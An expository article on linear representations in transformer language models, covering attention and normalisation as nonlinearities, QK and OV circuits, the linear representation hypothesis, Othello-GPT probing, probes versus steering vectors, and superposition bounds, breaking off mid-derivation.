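# Linear representations in transformers: when linear approximations hold and how softmax attention and layer normalisation break them

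## The parts of a transformer and which of them are linear

A transformer is a neural network that keeps one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its input, repeatedly adds to those vectors, and then uses the last one to predict the next token. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) proposed the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use some version of it. Interpretability researchers study a trained network's weights and activations (the numbers it computes as it processes an input) to work out how it arrives at its outputs. Much of their work relies on linear algebra, representing features as directions in the space of activations and parts of the network as matrices. A feature is a property of the input that the activations encode, such as whether a noun is plural.

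Transformers are natural candidates for linear analysis because most of their arithmetic is matrix multiplication and addition. However, every layer contains a few nonlinear operations.

### Linear maps, rank and the Jacobian

A function $f$ from vectors to vectors is a linear map if $f(ax + by) = a f(x) + b f(y)$ for all vectors $x, y$ and all numbers $a, b$. Doubling every coordinate is linear, as is multiplying by any matrix, and in finite dimensions every linear map is multiplication by some matrix. Linearity makes a network easier to analyse because a change $\delta$ in the input has the same effect from any starting point $x$: $f(x+\delta) - f(x) = f(\delta)$. An affine map is a linear map plus a constant, such as $f(x) = 3x + 1$. This function is not linear, since $f(2) = 7$ but $2f(1) = 8$. Raising $x$ by 1 always raises the output by 3, however, so for most purposes an affine map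 is as convenient as a linear one.

A subspace is a set of vectors that contains all sums and multiples of its members. In four dimensions, the vectors of the form $(0, a, b, c)$ make up a three-dimensional subspace. The rank of a matrix is the dimension of the subspace that its outputs fill, and its null space is the subspace of inputs that it maps to zero. The one-row matrix $(1\;\;0\;\;0\;\;0)$ returns the first coordinate of a vector and discards the other three, so its rank is 1 and its null space is the set of vectors $(0, a, b, c)$. The rank and the dimension of the null space always add up to the number of input coordinates, here $1 + 3 = 4$.

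The singular value decomposition factors any matrix as $M = U \Sigma V^\top$: a rotation (possibly with a reflection), then a stretch along perpendicular axes, then another rotation. The stretch factors are the singular values, and the number of nonzero ones is the rank. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}$$

has singular values 3 and 0.01. Strictly speaking its null space contains only the zero vector, but anything along the second axis comes out a hundredth as long as it went in. With a threshold of 0.1, say, that axis counts as the matrix's effective null space.

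The Jacobian of a nonlinear function is the matrix of its first derivatives at a chosen point, and it gives the best linear approximation to the function near that point. The function $f(x, y) = xy$ has Jacobian $(y\;\;x)$, which at the point $(2, 3)$ is $(3\;\;2)$. For a small step from there to $(2.1, 3.1)$, the Jacobian predicts a rise of 0.5, and the true rise is 0.51. For a larger step to $(4, 5)$, it predicts 10, and the true rise is 14.

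### One layer, step by step

The vector at position $i$, written $x_i$, is a column of $d$ numbers. The sequence of these vectors is the residual stream. Each $x_i$ starts as its token's embedding, a learned vector from a table with one entry per token in the vocabulary. *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (Serret, 2026) gives $d = 8192$ and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and $d = 5376$ and about 262,000 tokens for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

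A layer consists of an attention block and an MLP block (multi-layer perceptron), and each block adds its output to the stream. In the pre-norm design the layer normalises the input of each block and leaves the stream itself unnormalised:

$$\hat{x}_i = \mathrm{Norm}(x_i)$$

Vaswani and colleagues instead normalised after the addition, computing $\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x + \mathrm{Sublayer}(x))$, so everything passed between layers was rescaled. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) reports that the field had by then settled on normalising before each sublayer, although Serret notes that Gemma 3 normalises both before and after its blocks.

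Two forms of normalisation are common. LayerNorm subtracts from $x$ the mean $\mu$ of its coordinates, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a learned gain $\gamma$ to each coordinate and adds a learned bias $\beta$. RMSNorm skips the centring and the bias and divides by the root mean square:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{r(x)}, \qquad r(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_k x_k^2}$$

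Here $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and the formulas omit a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The denominator, $\sigma$ or $r(x)$, is the normalisation scale. Some form of normalisation is hard to avoid because each layer adds more vectors to the stream. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) attributes the stream's growing length to this accumulation.

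The attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head has a small internal dimension $d_h$ and computes from every normalised vector a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q \hat{x}_i, \qquad k_j = W_K \hat{x}_j, \qquad v_j = W_V \hat{x}_j$$

The attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ is the scaled dot product of query and key. Softmax then turns the scores at position $i$ into the attention pattern, a set of positive weights that sum to one:

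$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}$$

The sum runs only over positions up to $i$ because a model that predicts the next token must not see that token in advance. Vaswani and colleagues included the square root because they suspected that large scores would otherwise push softmax into regions where its gradient nearly vanishes. They reasoned that if the coordinates of $q$ and $k$ were independent with mean 0 and variance 1, $q \cdot k$ would have variance $d_h$.

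The head averages the values with these weights, and its output matrix $W_O$ carries the result back up to $d$ dimensions. The outputs of all the heads go into the stream:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad x_i' = x_i + \sum_{\text{heads}} h_i$$

The MLP block then treats each position by itself. It normalises again, multiplies by a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, applies a nonlinear function $\phi$ to each coordinate, and multiplies by a second matrix $W_{\text{out}}$:

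$$x_i'' = x_i' + W_{\text{out}}\, \phi\big(W_{\text{in}}\, \mathrm{Norm}(x_i')\big)$$

In the original transformer, $\phi$ was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The space between the two matrices is typically four times as wide as the stream (*Attention mechanisms in neural networks*, 2026). After the last layer, the model normalises once more and multiplies by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to produce the logits, one number per vocabulary entry. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

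Normalisation and the MLP act on each position separately, so in a model built this way only attention moves information between positions. *Sightline* (2026), a paper on tracing data through applications built on language models, bases its theory on that fact. It notes that hybrid models are an exception because they replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which also move information between positions.

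Production models vary the details, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several examples. Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share their keys and values, and a gated MLP called SwiGLU. DeepSeek-V3 uses mixture-of-experts blocks, which send each token through only a few of many MLPs. These variants change the matrices and the shape of $\phi$, but they keep softmax, the normalisation scale and a nonlinear MLP.

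### The QK and OV matrices

The equations above follow the order in which a computer evaluates them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) rearranges them into a form that is slower to run but easier to reason about. Most later work on attention heads uses this form.

They started with how the heads combine. Vaswani and colleagues had described the heads' results as one long stacked vector that a single large output matrix multiplies. Cut that matrix into one block per head and the product becomes a sum:

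$$\begin{pmatrix} W_O^1 & W_O^2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \end{pmatrix} = W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2$$

So the heads of one layer contribute independently, and this is an identity with no approximation in it. Substituting the definitions of query, key and value then shows that the four matrices of a head only ever appear in two products:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\hat{x}_i^\top W_{QK}\, \hat{x}_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \quad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K; \qquad\quad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, \hat{x}_j, \quad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

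The QK matrix determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it copies from a position it attends to. (Ferrando and colleagues write vectors as rows, so their products run in the opposite order, $W_V W_O$ and $W_Q W_K^\top$.) Both matrices are $d \times d$, but neither can have a rank above $d_h$, because each is the product of two matrices whose shared dimension is the head's smaller dimension, $d_h$. Elhage and colleagues mostly studied models with 12 heads of dimension 64, so $d$ was 768 and each of these matrices had rank at most 64.

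The individual coordinates of a query or a key mean little, because replacing $W_Q$ with $R W_Q$ and $W_K$ with $(R^{-1})^\top W_K$ leaves every score the same for any invertible matrix $R$. Rotary position encoding complicates this by rotating queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, so a head in effect has one QK matrix for each distance between tokens.

In models with one attention layer and no MLP, Elhage and colleagues could multiply these matrices into a single table, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix. The table shows how much attending to each token raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token. For a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, it has about 2.5 billion entries. Using eigenvalues as a rough test, they judged that 10 of the 12 heads in one model mainly copied, meaning that attending to a token made the model more likely to predict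 that token next.

The split also explains a kind of mistake. The QK matrix determines how much the head attends to "keep" from the current word, and the OV matrix determines how attending to "keep" changes the probability of each next word, whatever the current word is. So if a head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at", it must also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues found these errors to be very common in the expanded weights.

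"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" leaves out biases and LayerNorm. Omitting the biases is harmless, because a weight matrix can absorb them if one coordinate of its input always equals 1. Omitting LayerNorm matters more, because it merges into the neighbouring matrices only "up to a variable scaling".

### Which operations are linear

| Operation | Formula | Kind |
|---|---|---|
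| Adding a block's output to the residual stream | $x + h$ | linear |
| Query, key, value, output and MLP matrices; unembedding | $Wx$ | linear (affine with a bias) |
| Centring and gain in normalisation | $\gamma \odot (x - \mu)$ | linear |
| Attention scores | $\hat{x}_i^\top W_{QK}\, \hat{x}_j$ | bilinear |
| Weighted sum of values | $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$ | linear in the values if the weights stay fixed |
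| Division by the normalisation scale | $x / r(x)$ | nonlinear |
| Softmax | $e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_l e^{s_{il}}$ | nonlinear |
| MLP activation | $\phi(x)$ | nonlinear |

Bilinear means linear in each of two arguments while the other stays fixed, like the function $xy$ above. When the vector at the query position is fixed, the score is a linear function of the vector at the key position, but doubling both vectors quadruples the score.

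Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, describes self-attention as a repeated "bilinear–softmax–linear" composition. As the table notes, an attention head is linear only if its attention pattern is held fixed, because the attention weights depend on the same residual stream as the values. Elhage and colleagues "freeze" the patterns from one run of the model for this reason, and they add that they cannot linearise an MLP in a similar way because of its activation function.

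The only nonlinear step in LayerNorm is the division by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean is a matrix multiplication, the gain is a diagonal matrix, and the bias is a constant. Published equations often leave the division out. Barez and colleagues omit it from their account of a layer, and Ferrando and colleagues omit it from their formula for the logits, which then split into one term per component. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) includes the division. The logits still split into one term per component, but every term is scaled by a common factor that depends on the sum of all the components' outputs.

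### Storage and response

"Linear" can describe how a transformer represents a feature or how it responds to changes in that feature. A feature has a linear representation if its value corresponds to the activations' component along a fixed direction or within a fixed subspace. The network responds linearly if its later activations and output change in proportion to changes in the feature's value.

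A network can respond linearly to changes in its activations without representing a given feature linearly, and vice versa. For example, if a network consists only of matrices and its activations hold two bits as a pair of coordinates, its response to any change in those activations is exactly linear. But the network does not linearly represent the feature "the two bits differ", which is true of $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ and false of $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, because no direction in the plane separates the true cases from the false ones. The opposite case, in which features are stored linearly but the response is nonlinear, is normal in an attention head, and a four-dimensional example is enough to show it.

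### A head small enough to compute by hand

Let $d = 4$, and let the residual stream hold two source tokens:

$$A = (1, 1, 1, 1), \qquad B = (-1, -1, 1, 1)$$

The normalisation is RMSNorm without gain. In both vectors the squared coordinates average to 1, so RMSNorm divides by 1 and leaves them unchanged. LayerNorm would not work here because centring would turn $A$ into the zero vector.

There is one head, with $d_h = 1$, so that queries, keys and values are single numbers and the factor $\sqrt{d_h}$ is 1. Its key is the first coordinate and its value is the second:

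$$W_K = (1\;\;0\;\;0\;\;0), \qquad W_V = (0\;\;1\;\;0\;\;0)$$

So $k_A = 1$, $k_B = -1$, $v_A = 1$ and $v_B = -1$. The third and fourth coordinates don't affect the keys or values, but they do count towards each vector's length. The query, a scalar $q$, comes from a later position. A real causal head would also score that later position, but in this example it scores only $A$ and $B$.

The scores are $q$ for $A$ and $-q$ for $B$, and softmax gives the weights

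$$a_A = \frac{e^{q}}{e^{q} + e^{-q}}, \qquad a_B = \frac{e^{-q}}{e^{q} + e^{-q}}$$

Since the values are $1$ and $-1$, the weighted sum is just the difference of the two weights:

$$a_A v_A + a_B v_B = a_A - a_B = \frac{e^{q} - e^{-q}}{e^{q} + e^{-q}} = \tanh(q)$$

At $q = 1$ the weights are 0.881 and 0.119, and the head's output is 0.762. The output matrix would multiply this number by a fixed column of four entries. That step is linear, so we can omit it here and treat the scalar as the head's output.

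Suppose $q$ is a feature, stored at the later position as the component along the direction that $W_Q$ selects. This storage is linear, and a single matrix multiplication recovers $q$ exactly, but the head's response depends on $q$ nonlinearly, through a hyperbolic tangent.

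## What it means to say a feature is linearly represented

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks store features linearly. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. The phrase does not always have the same meaning in these papers, and a result that refutes one version may not refute another.

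### Features as directions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the definition that most later work starts from. It has two parts. Activations decompose into features that people can understand independently of one another, and each feature has its own direction. If feature $i$ has direction $W_i$ and value $z_i$ on some input, the activation vector is

$$x = \sum_i z_i W_i$$

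The features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input text, but only the step from feature values to activations has to be linear. Elhage and colleagues expected networks to tend to represent features linearly because a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in one step, whereas decoding a nonlinear representation would usually take several layers.

The definition depends heavily on the word "feature", which is hard to define. "Toy Models of Superposition" considers counting any function of the input, then only properties that people can understand. It leans towards properties to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though it acknowledges that this is slightly circular. It also notes that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. For example, a vector of two bits is a linear representation of each bit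 but not of whether the two differ.

### All features or some, lines or subspaces

The claim that "networks represent features as directions" can be read in a strong form, in which every feature that a network uses has a linear direction, or a weak form, in which some do. Lewis Smith drew this distinction in a 2024 post on the AI Alignment Forum, and Lee and colleagues adopt his names for the two forms.

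The days of the week look like a counterexample to the strong form. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the days arranged in order around a circle in the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. A single direction can't capture a circle, because almost every value along a line through the circle corresponds to two different points on it.

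However, a circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace. An early draft of the paper prompted a discussion of this point, including a 2024 note by Chris Olah, and Engels and colleagues agree with the discussion's conclusion. They describe their circles as linear in that a low-dimensional subspace contains them, and as nonlinear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension. So the days of the week refute the strong form only if "linear" means "along a line" rather than "within a subspace".

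Saying that a subspace represents a feature is informative only if the subspace is small and holds the relevant information, because the whole activation space is also a subspace and trivially contains every feature. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) examines a stronger claim, the linear subspace hypothesis, under which a linear subspace encodes all the information about a concept such as verbal number. In its experiments, erasing a subspace removed most but not all of the information about verbal number.

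There is also a risk of bundling unrelated things together. The latitude and longitude of a place make a two-dimensional object, but it would be simpler to treat them as two features. Engels and colleagues therefore call a multidimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts $a$ and $b$ that meet either of two conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, so that $p(a, b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. Latitude and longitude might be an example.
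- The parts are never active together, as with a separate direction for each breed of dog.

Points around a circle meet neither condition, because knowing the horizontal coordinate narrows the vertical one to two values, and rotating the axes doesn't help. Real data rarely fits such definitions exactly, so they also measure how reducible a feature is in two ways. One is the smallest mutual information between the parts under any rotation, and the other is the largest share of active points that fall in a narrow band around zero along some direction. Their revised hypothesis replaces each direction $W_i$ with a matrix $V_i$ with one column per dimension of the feature, so that $x = \sum_i V_i f_i$ with every $f_i$ irreducible.

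### Subtracting, measuring and intervening

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) started from pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as "king" and "queen". Lee and colleagues set out the three forms that resulted. With $h(\cdot)$ for the activation vector, they are:

| Form | Formula | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace | $h(\text{queen}) - h(\text{king}) \approx v$ | every pair for the concept differs along a shared subspace |
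| Measurement | $\text{feature}(x) = h(x)^\top v$ | a linear function recovers the concept's value |
| Intervention | $h(\text{king}) + \alpha v \approx h(\text{queen})$ | adding a vector changes the concept |

The published definition of the intervention form is stricter than the formula suggests. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) restates it with two requirements. Adding any positive multiple of $v$ must make the attribute more probable in every context, and it must not change the probability of any causally separable attribute, meaning roughly one that can vary independently of the first.

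At the end of the network, measurement follows directly from softmax. The next-token probabilities for "queen" and "king" have the same denominator, which cancels in their ratio. If $u_y$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $y$, then

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = h(x)^\top (u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}})$$

This derivation applies only to the vector that the unembedding matrix multiplies. Lee and colleagues stress that much of the theory has the same limit, although experimenters keep finding the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. In one broad study they cite, probing and steering worked best at the 15th of 28 layers. They list this mismatch between theory and experiment as an open problem.

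Some features don't come in pairs. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it made the model write more about the bridge. The subspace form doesn't apply here because the Golden Gate Bridge has no natural opposite to subtract, but one can still measure the feature and intervene on it.

In the four-dimensional example, $A = (1,1,1,1)$ and $B = (-1,-1,1,1)$ can serve as a pair. Their difference is $v = (2,2,0,0)$, which satisfies all three forms: $v^\top A = 4$, $v^\top B = -4$, and $B + v = A$. More generally, adding $\alpha v$ raises the measured value by $\alpha \lVert v \rVert^2$, which is $8\alpha$ here. This agreement assumes that the same vector is used to measure and to intervene.

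### A version that could turn out false

The weak form, that some features are linear, is very hard to refute, because a counterexample shows only that one feature isn't linear. Read literally, it is already true, since good examples exist. But it doesn't justify much. Many of the papers that Lee and colleagues surveyed cite the hypothesis as their reason for using linear tools, and those tools require the feature being studied to be linear in the layer being studied.

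Collecting more examples doesn't establish a general claim either. Studies can give different features the same name. One defines gender by word pairs like "king" and "queen", and another by sentences about nurses. Results from the models that researchers tested may not hold for the new models that replace them. Results also depend on the test set. GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, scored 75% on one set of analogies and below 30% on a larger one.

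Lee and colleagues propose to fix four things before making any claim: the model, the location $l$ of the representation, the feature with its correct values $y(x)$, and the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs. They then separate two claims that the literature often runs together. The claim about formation is that a linear readout of the activations gets the feature right to within a stated tolerance $\varepsilon$:

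$$\exists\, W, b: \quad \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,\text{loss}\big(W h_l(x) + b,\; y(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the left side is the readout's error rate. The claim about use is that the rest of the network relies on that representation. The test is to edit the representation and check that the output changes as it would if the feature had been different. A representation can pass the test of formation and fail the test of use, because a network may carry information that the rest of the network doesn't use.

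### Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT, a small model trained on the board game Othello, shows why the choice of feature matters. It has eight layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream, and was trained on sequences of legal moves with no description of the board or the rules. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that a nonlinear probe (a small network trained to predict the board from the activations) recovered the position accurately while linear probes did poorly, which seemed to be evidence of a nonlinear representation.

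Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the squares. Where earlier probes had classified each square as black, white or empty, theirs classified it as belonging to the player about to move ("mine"), belonging to the opponent ("yours"), or empty. These are their accuracies in percent at three of the eight points they probed:

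| Probe | Earliest | Fifth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black / white / empty | 62.2 | 75.0 | 74.4 |
| Nonlinear, black / white / empty | 63.4 | 97.5 | 98.3 |
| Linear, mine / yours / empty | 90.9 | 99 | 99.5 |
| Linear, on an untrained network | 37 | 34.8 | 34.5 |

Guessing each square's most common state for that stage of the game is 61.8% accurate, so the linear probe for colour starts out barely better than this baseline. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly identical figures for "mine" and "yours", rising from 90.8% to 99.5%, and finds that a linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer Othello-GPT.

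A little algebra suggests why colour is harder for a linear probe. Let $m$ be $+1$ for a disc that is "mine" and $-1$ for "yours", and let $t$ be $+1$ when black is to move and $-1$ when white is. The disc's colour is then the product $mt$, which is $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white. If the network stores $m$ and $t$ along separate directions, no linear function can compute this product, just as none can compute whether two bits differ, but a nonlinear probe can.

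With a tolerance of 5% error, "mine against yours" passes the formation test from the third point onwards, and "black against white" fails it everywhere. To test whether the model uses these directions, Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream at every layer and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Across 1,000 test cases with flipped discs, the model averaged 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it. The original study's more elaborate method, which adjusts activations by gradient descent on a nonlinear probe, averaged 0.12. The model doesn't rely only on the board to find legal moves, however. In the second half of a game, it often found the right moves before the layer where the probes could recover the full board.

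Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call it a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity used in Newton's law of gravity. Specifying $y(x)$ in advance at least prevents researchers from choosing the description after seeing the result.

### Probes and steering vectors

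In that intervention, Nanda and colleagues used the weights of a probe as the vector to add. This is common practice, but Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that it conflates two kinds of mathematical object. A steering vector $v$ is a displacement from one activation vector to another. A probe $w$ is a function that takes an activation vector $h$ and returns the number $w^\top h$. The difference is easy to miss because computers store both as lists of $d$ numbers.

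The difference shows up when the coordinates change. Suppose an invertible matrix $T$ re-expresses every activation as $h' = Th$. Displacements change in the same way as activations, while a probe has to change in the opposite way to keep returning the same numbers:

$$v' = T v, \qquad w' = (T^{-1})^\top w$$

In the four-dimensional example, $w = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0)$ returns 1 on $A$ and $-1$ on $B$, and $v = (2, 2, 0, 0)$ turns $B$ into $A$. The two are parallel, so their cosine similarity is 1. Now express the first coordinate in units a tenth of the size, which makes every entry there ten times larger. The displacement becomes $(20, 2, 0, 0)$ and the probe becomes $(0.05, 0.5, 0, 0)$. The probe still returns 1 and $-1$, and the displacement still turns $B$ into $A$, but their cosine similarity has dropped to 0.20. (To compute the same outputs, the network's matrices and its RMSNorm would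 need matching changes.)

Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, no rule for turning probes into nonzero steering vectors works consistently under every such change. In the example, take the probe $w = (1, 0, 0, 0)$ and suppose a rule assigns it the displacement $(a, b, c, d)$. If the rule is consistent, any change of coordinates that leaves the probe unchanged must also leave the displacement unchanged. Adding the first coordinate to the second is one such change, and it turns the displacement into $(a, a+b, c, d)$, so $a = 0$. Doubling the last three coordinates is another, so $b = c = d = 0$ and the displacement is zero.

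Choosing an inner product, which fixes lengths and angles, links probes to steering vectors. This link stays the same under rotations, reflections and shifts, and also under uniform rescaling if only direction matters. So comparing a probe with a steering vector by their cosine requires choosing angles, and adding the probe's weights to the activations requires choosing lengths as well.

Even with the coordinates fixed, a perfect probe can be a bad steering vector. The probe $(1,0,0,0)$ separates $A$ from $B$. Adding twice this vector to $B$ gives $(1,-1,1,1)$, which the probe scores the same as $A$. But the head's key comes from the first coordinate and its value from the second, so the value is still $-1$. With $q = 1$, the unedited head outputs 0.762. If $v$ turns $B$ fully into $A$, both values are 1 and the output rises to 1. With the probe's vector, the two positions get equal weight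 and have values of 1 and $-1$, so the output falls to 0. The Othello result is therefore evidence that those probe directions also work as displacements in that model, which probe accuracy alone could not show.

The "group action" in the paper's title is a rule for how each object transforms under a chosen set of coordinate changes. Yao and colleagues want every claim about a representation to specify that set, the kind of object, the procedure that produces it and the property claimed for it. For example, the difference between two average activations transforms properly under any invertible linear map, but the leading principal component does not, because it depends on variance, which changes when an axis is stretched. They find breaches of these requirements within single studies. One influential paper on how chat models refuse requests adds a difference of averages at its natural length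 in one experiment, and in another removes the component along its direction, where length has no effect. Both experiments work, but Yao and colleagues think they support a weaker conclusion than "a single refusal direction".

They also reply to several objections, including that the requirements are empty because any claim passes if one allows few enough coordinate changes. They agree that passing means little by itself, and propose judging a claim by the largest set of changes under which it holds. At a minimum, a claim about the model must hold under every change that leaves the model's function the same, such as reparameterising queries and keys.

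Another objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about the model one actually has. They accept this, but say that the fact is only about those weights, and that generalising from it requires evidence from other seeds and training runs. That seems right, although someone who only wants to steer one deployed model may not need to generalise.

Formal definitions of linear representation do more than relabel known assumptions, as a current dispute shows. Park and colleagues chose an inner product under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular, and critics answered that random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. Once both sides state their geometry, they can argue about which inner product the evidence supports.

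### Storing a feature and being able to read it

Elhage and colleagues described a benefit of linear storage: the next layer can easily read a feature that has a direction by selecting that direction. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that having a direction doesn't guarantee a feature is easy to read when there are more features than dimensions, a situation known as superposition.

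In their model, $m$ features have values $z = (z_1, \dots, z_m)$, and the activations are exactly $Az$, where $A$ is a matrix with $d$ rows whose columns $a_i$ are the features' representation vectors. This is linear representation. Linear accessibility is the further requirement that each feature has a probe vector $b_i$ with

$$|\,b_i^\top A z - z_i\,| < \varepsilon$$

for every allowed $z$. They allow any $z$ that is $k$-sparse, meaning that at most $k$ features are nonzero, with values between $-1$ and 1. Accessibility can also occur without representation. If the activations are $(z, z^2)$, the first coordinate returns $z$ exactly, although the activations don't move along a fixed direction as $z$ changes. The formation test of Lee and colleagues is a test of accessibility in this sense.

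One of the toy models in *Toy Models of Superposition* shows that features can each have their own direction without those directions being at right angles. The model was trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually nonzero, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged their directions as a regular pentagon.

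The pentagon's directions are $P_1$ to $P_5$ in order, and each feature is either present (1) or absent (0). Linear probes work if at most one feature is present. The probe $P_1$ returns 1 for its own feature and at most 0.31 for any other, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. Linear probes fail when two features can be present, because $P_1 + P_3 = 0.618\,P_2$. The activation for features 1 and 3 together therefore lies on the line segment between zero (nothing present) and $P_2$ (only feature 2 present). Feature 1 is absent at both ends of that segment, so a linear probe for it must be below its threshold there. The probe is then also below its threshold everywhere in between, and misses feature 1. A nonlinear decoder can still identify which features are present, because the 16 combinations of at most two features all produce different points.

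Garg and colleagues work out how this gap grows. With nonlinear decoding, classical results on compressed sensing guarantee exact recovery with

$$d = O\!\left(k \log \tfrac{m}{k}\right)$$

dimensions, by choosing, from all the feature values consistent with the activations, those with the smallest sum of absolute values. For linear decoding, they prove that the first quantity below is enough and that the second is necessary, up to constant factors that depend on $\varepsilon$:

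$$d = O_\varepsilon\big(k^2 \log m\big), \qquad d = \Omega_\varepsilon\!\left(\frac{k^2}{\log k} \log \frac{m}{k}\right)$$

The second bound requires $\varepsilon$ to exceed $\sqrt{5}\,k^{3/2}/\sqrt{m}$, which is a mild condition when $m$ is large. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the number of dimensions needed for nonlinear decoding and roughly quadruples the number needed for linear decoding.

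The proof that $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough uses random directions. Give each feature a vector with entries $\pm 1/\sqrt{d}$, chosen by coin flips, and use the same vector as its probe. If every pair of vectors has an inner product below $\varepsilon/k$ in absolute value, then $k$ active features together disturb any reading by less than $\varepsilon$. A given pair violates this with probability at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2k^2}$. There are fewer than $m^2/2$ pairs, so some choice of vectors works whenever

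$$m < e^{\,d\varepsilon^2/4k^2}$$

For $d = 8192$ (the width of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3) and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the formula guarantees about 780 million features if at most 5 are active at once. If 10 can be active, it guarantees only 167, fewer than the 8,192 that perpendicular directions would provide. The guarantee holds even for the worst combination of features, so a real model could do much better on typical text.

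The lower bound starts from the matrix $B^\top A$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the response of probe $i$ to feature $j$. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most $d$. A theorem of Alon (2003) implies that a low-rank matrix with such a diagonal must have some off-diagonal entries that aren't tiny. If $d$ is too small, every large enough group of features therefore contains an interfering pair. A counting argument shows that, for some probe, $2k$ other features each change its output by more than $\varepsilon/k$. At least $k$ of them change it in the same direction, and together they push the error past $\varepsilon$. A bound of the same order holds for present-or-absent features even if the probe has a bias and an activation function such as ReLU, so it also applies to a single neuron in the next layer.

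For accurate reading, each probe vector must be nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' representation vectors, but the features' representation vectors need not be perpendicular to one another. Garg and colleagues construct cases in which every probe is accurate even though all the representation vectors point in almost the same direction, all the probe vectors point in almost the same direction, and each feature's probe vector is nearly perpendicular to its own representation vector. Such arrangements need long vectors. If every vector has length close to 1 and $\varepsilon$ is small, each feature's probe and representation vectors nearly coincide, and different features' vectors are nearly perpendicular.

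## When features are stored as linear subspaces and when they are not

The usual explanation of why a network would store features along fixed directions starts from the network's last step, where softmax turns dot products into next-token probabilities. This explanation applies only to the last layer, and it relies on an assumption about text that is only approximately true.

### From log-odds to parallel differences

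The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are $h(x)^\top (u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}})$, where $h(x)$ is the final vector for context $x$ and $u_y$ is token $y$'s row of the unembedding matrix. The same formula holds for any two tokens, related or not, in every model with a softmax output, trained or untrained, so by itself it is not evidence about how a model represents concepts.

The concept enters through an assumption about what the model has learned, namely that gender shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every pair of words. In every context $x$,

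$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \log \frac{P(\text{woman} \mid x)}{P(\text{man} \mid x)}$$

Substituting the dot products and subtracting gives

$$h(x)^\top \big[(u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}}) - (u_{\text{woman}} - u_{\text{man}})\big] = 0$$

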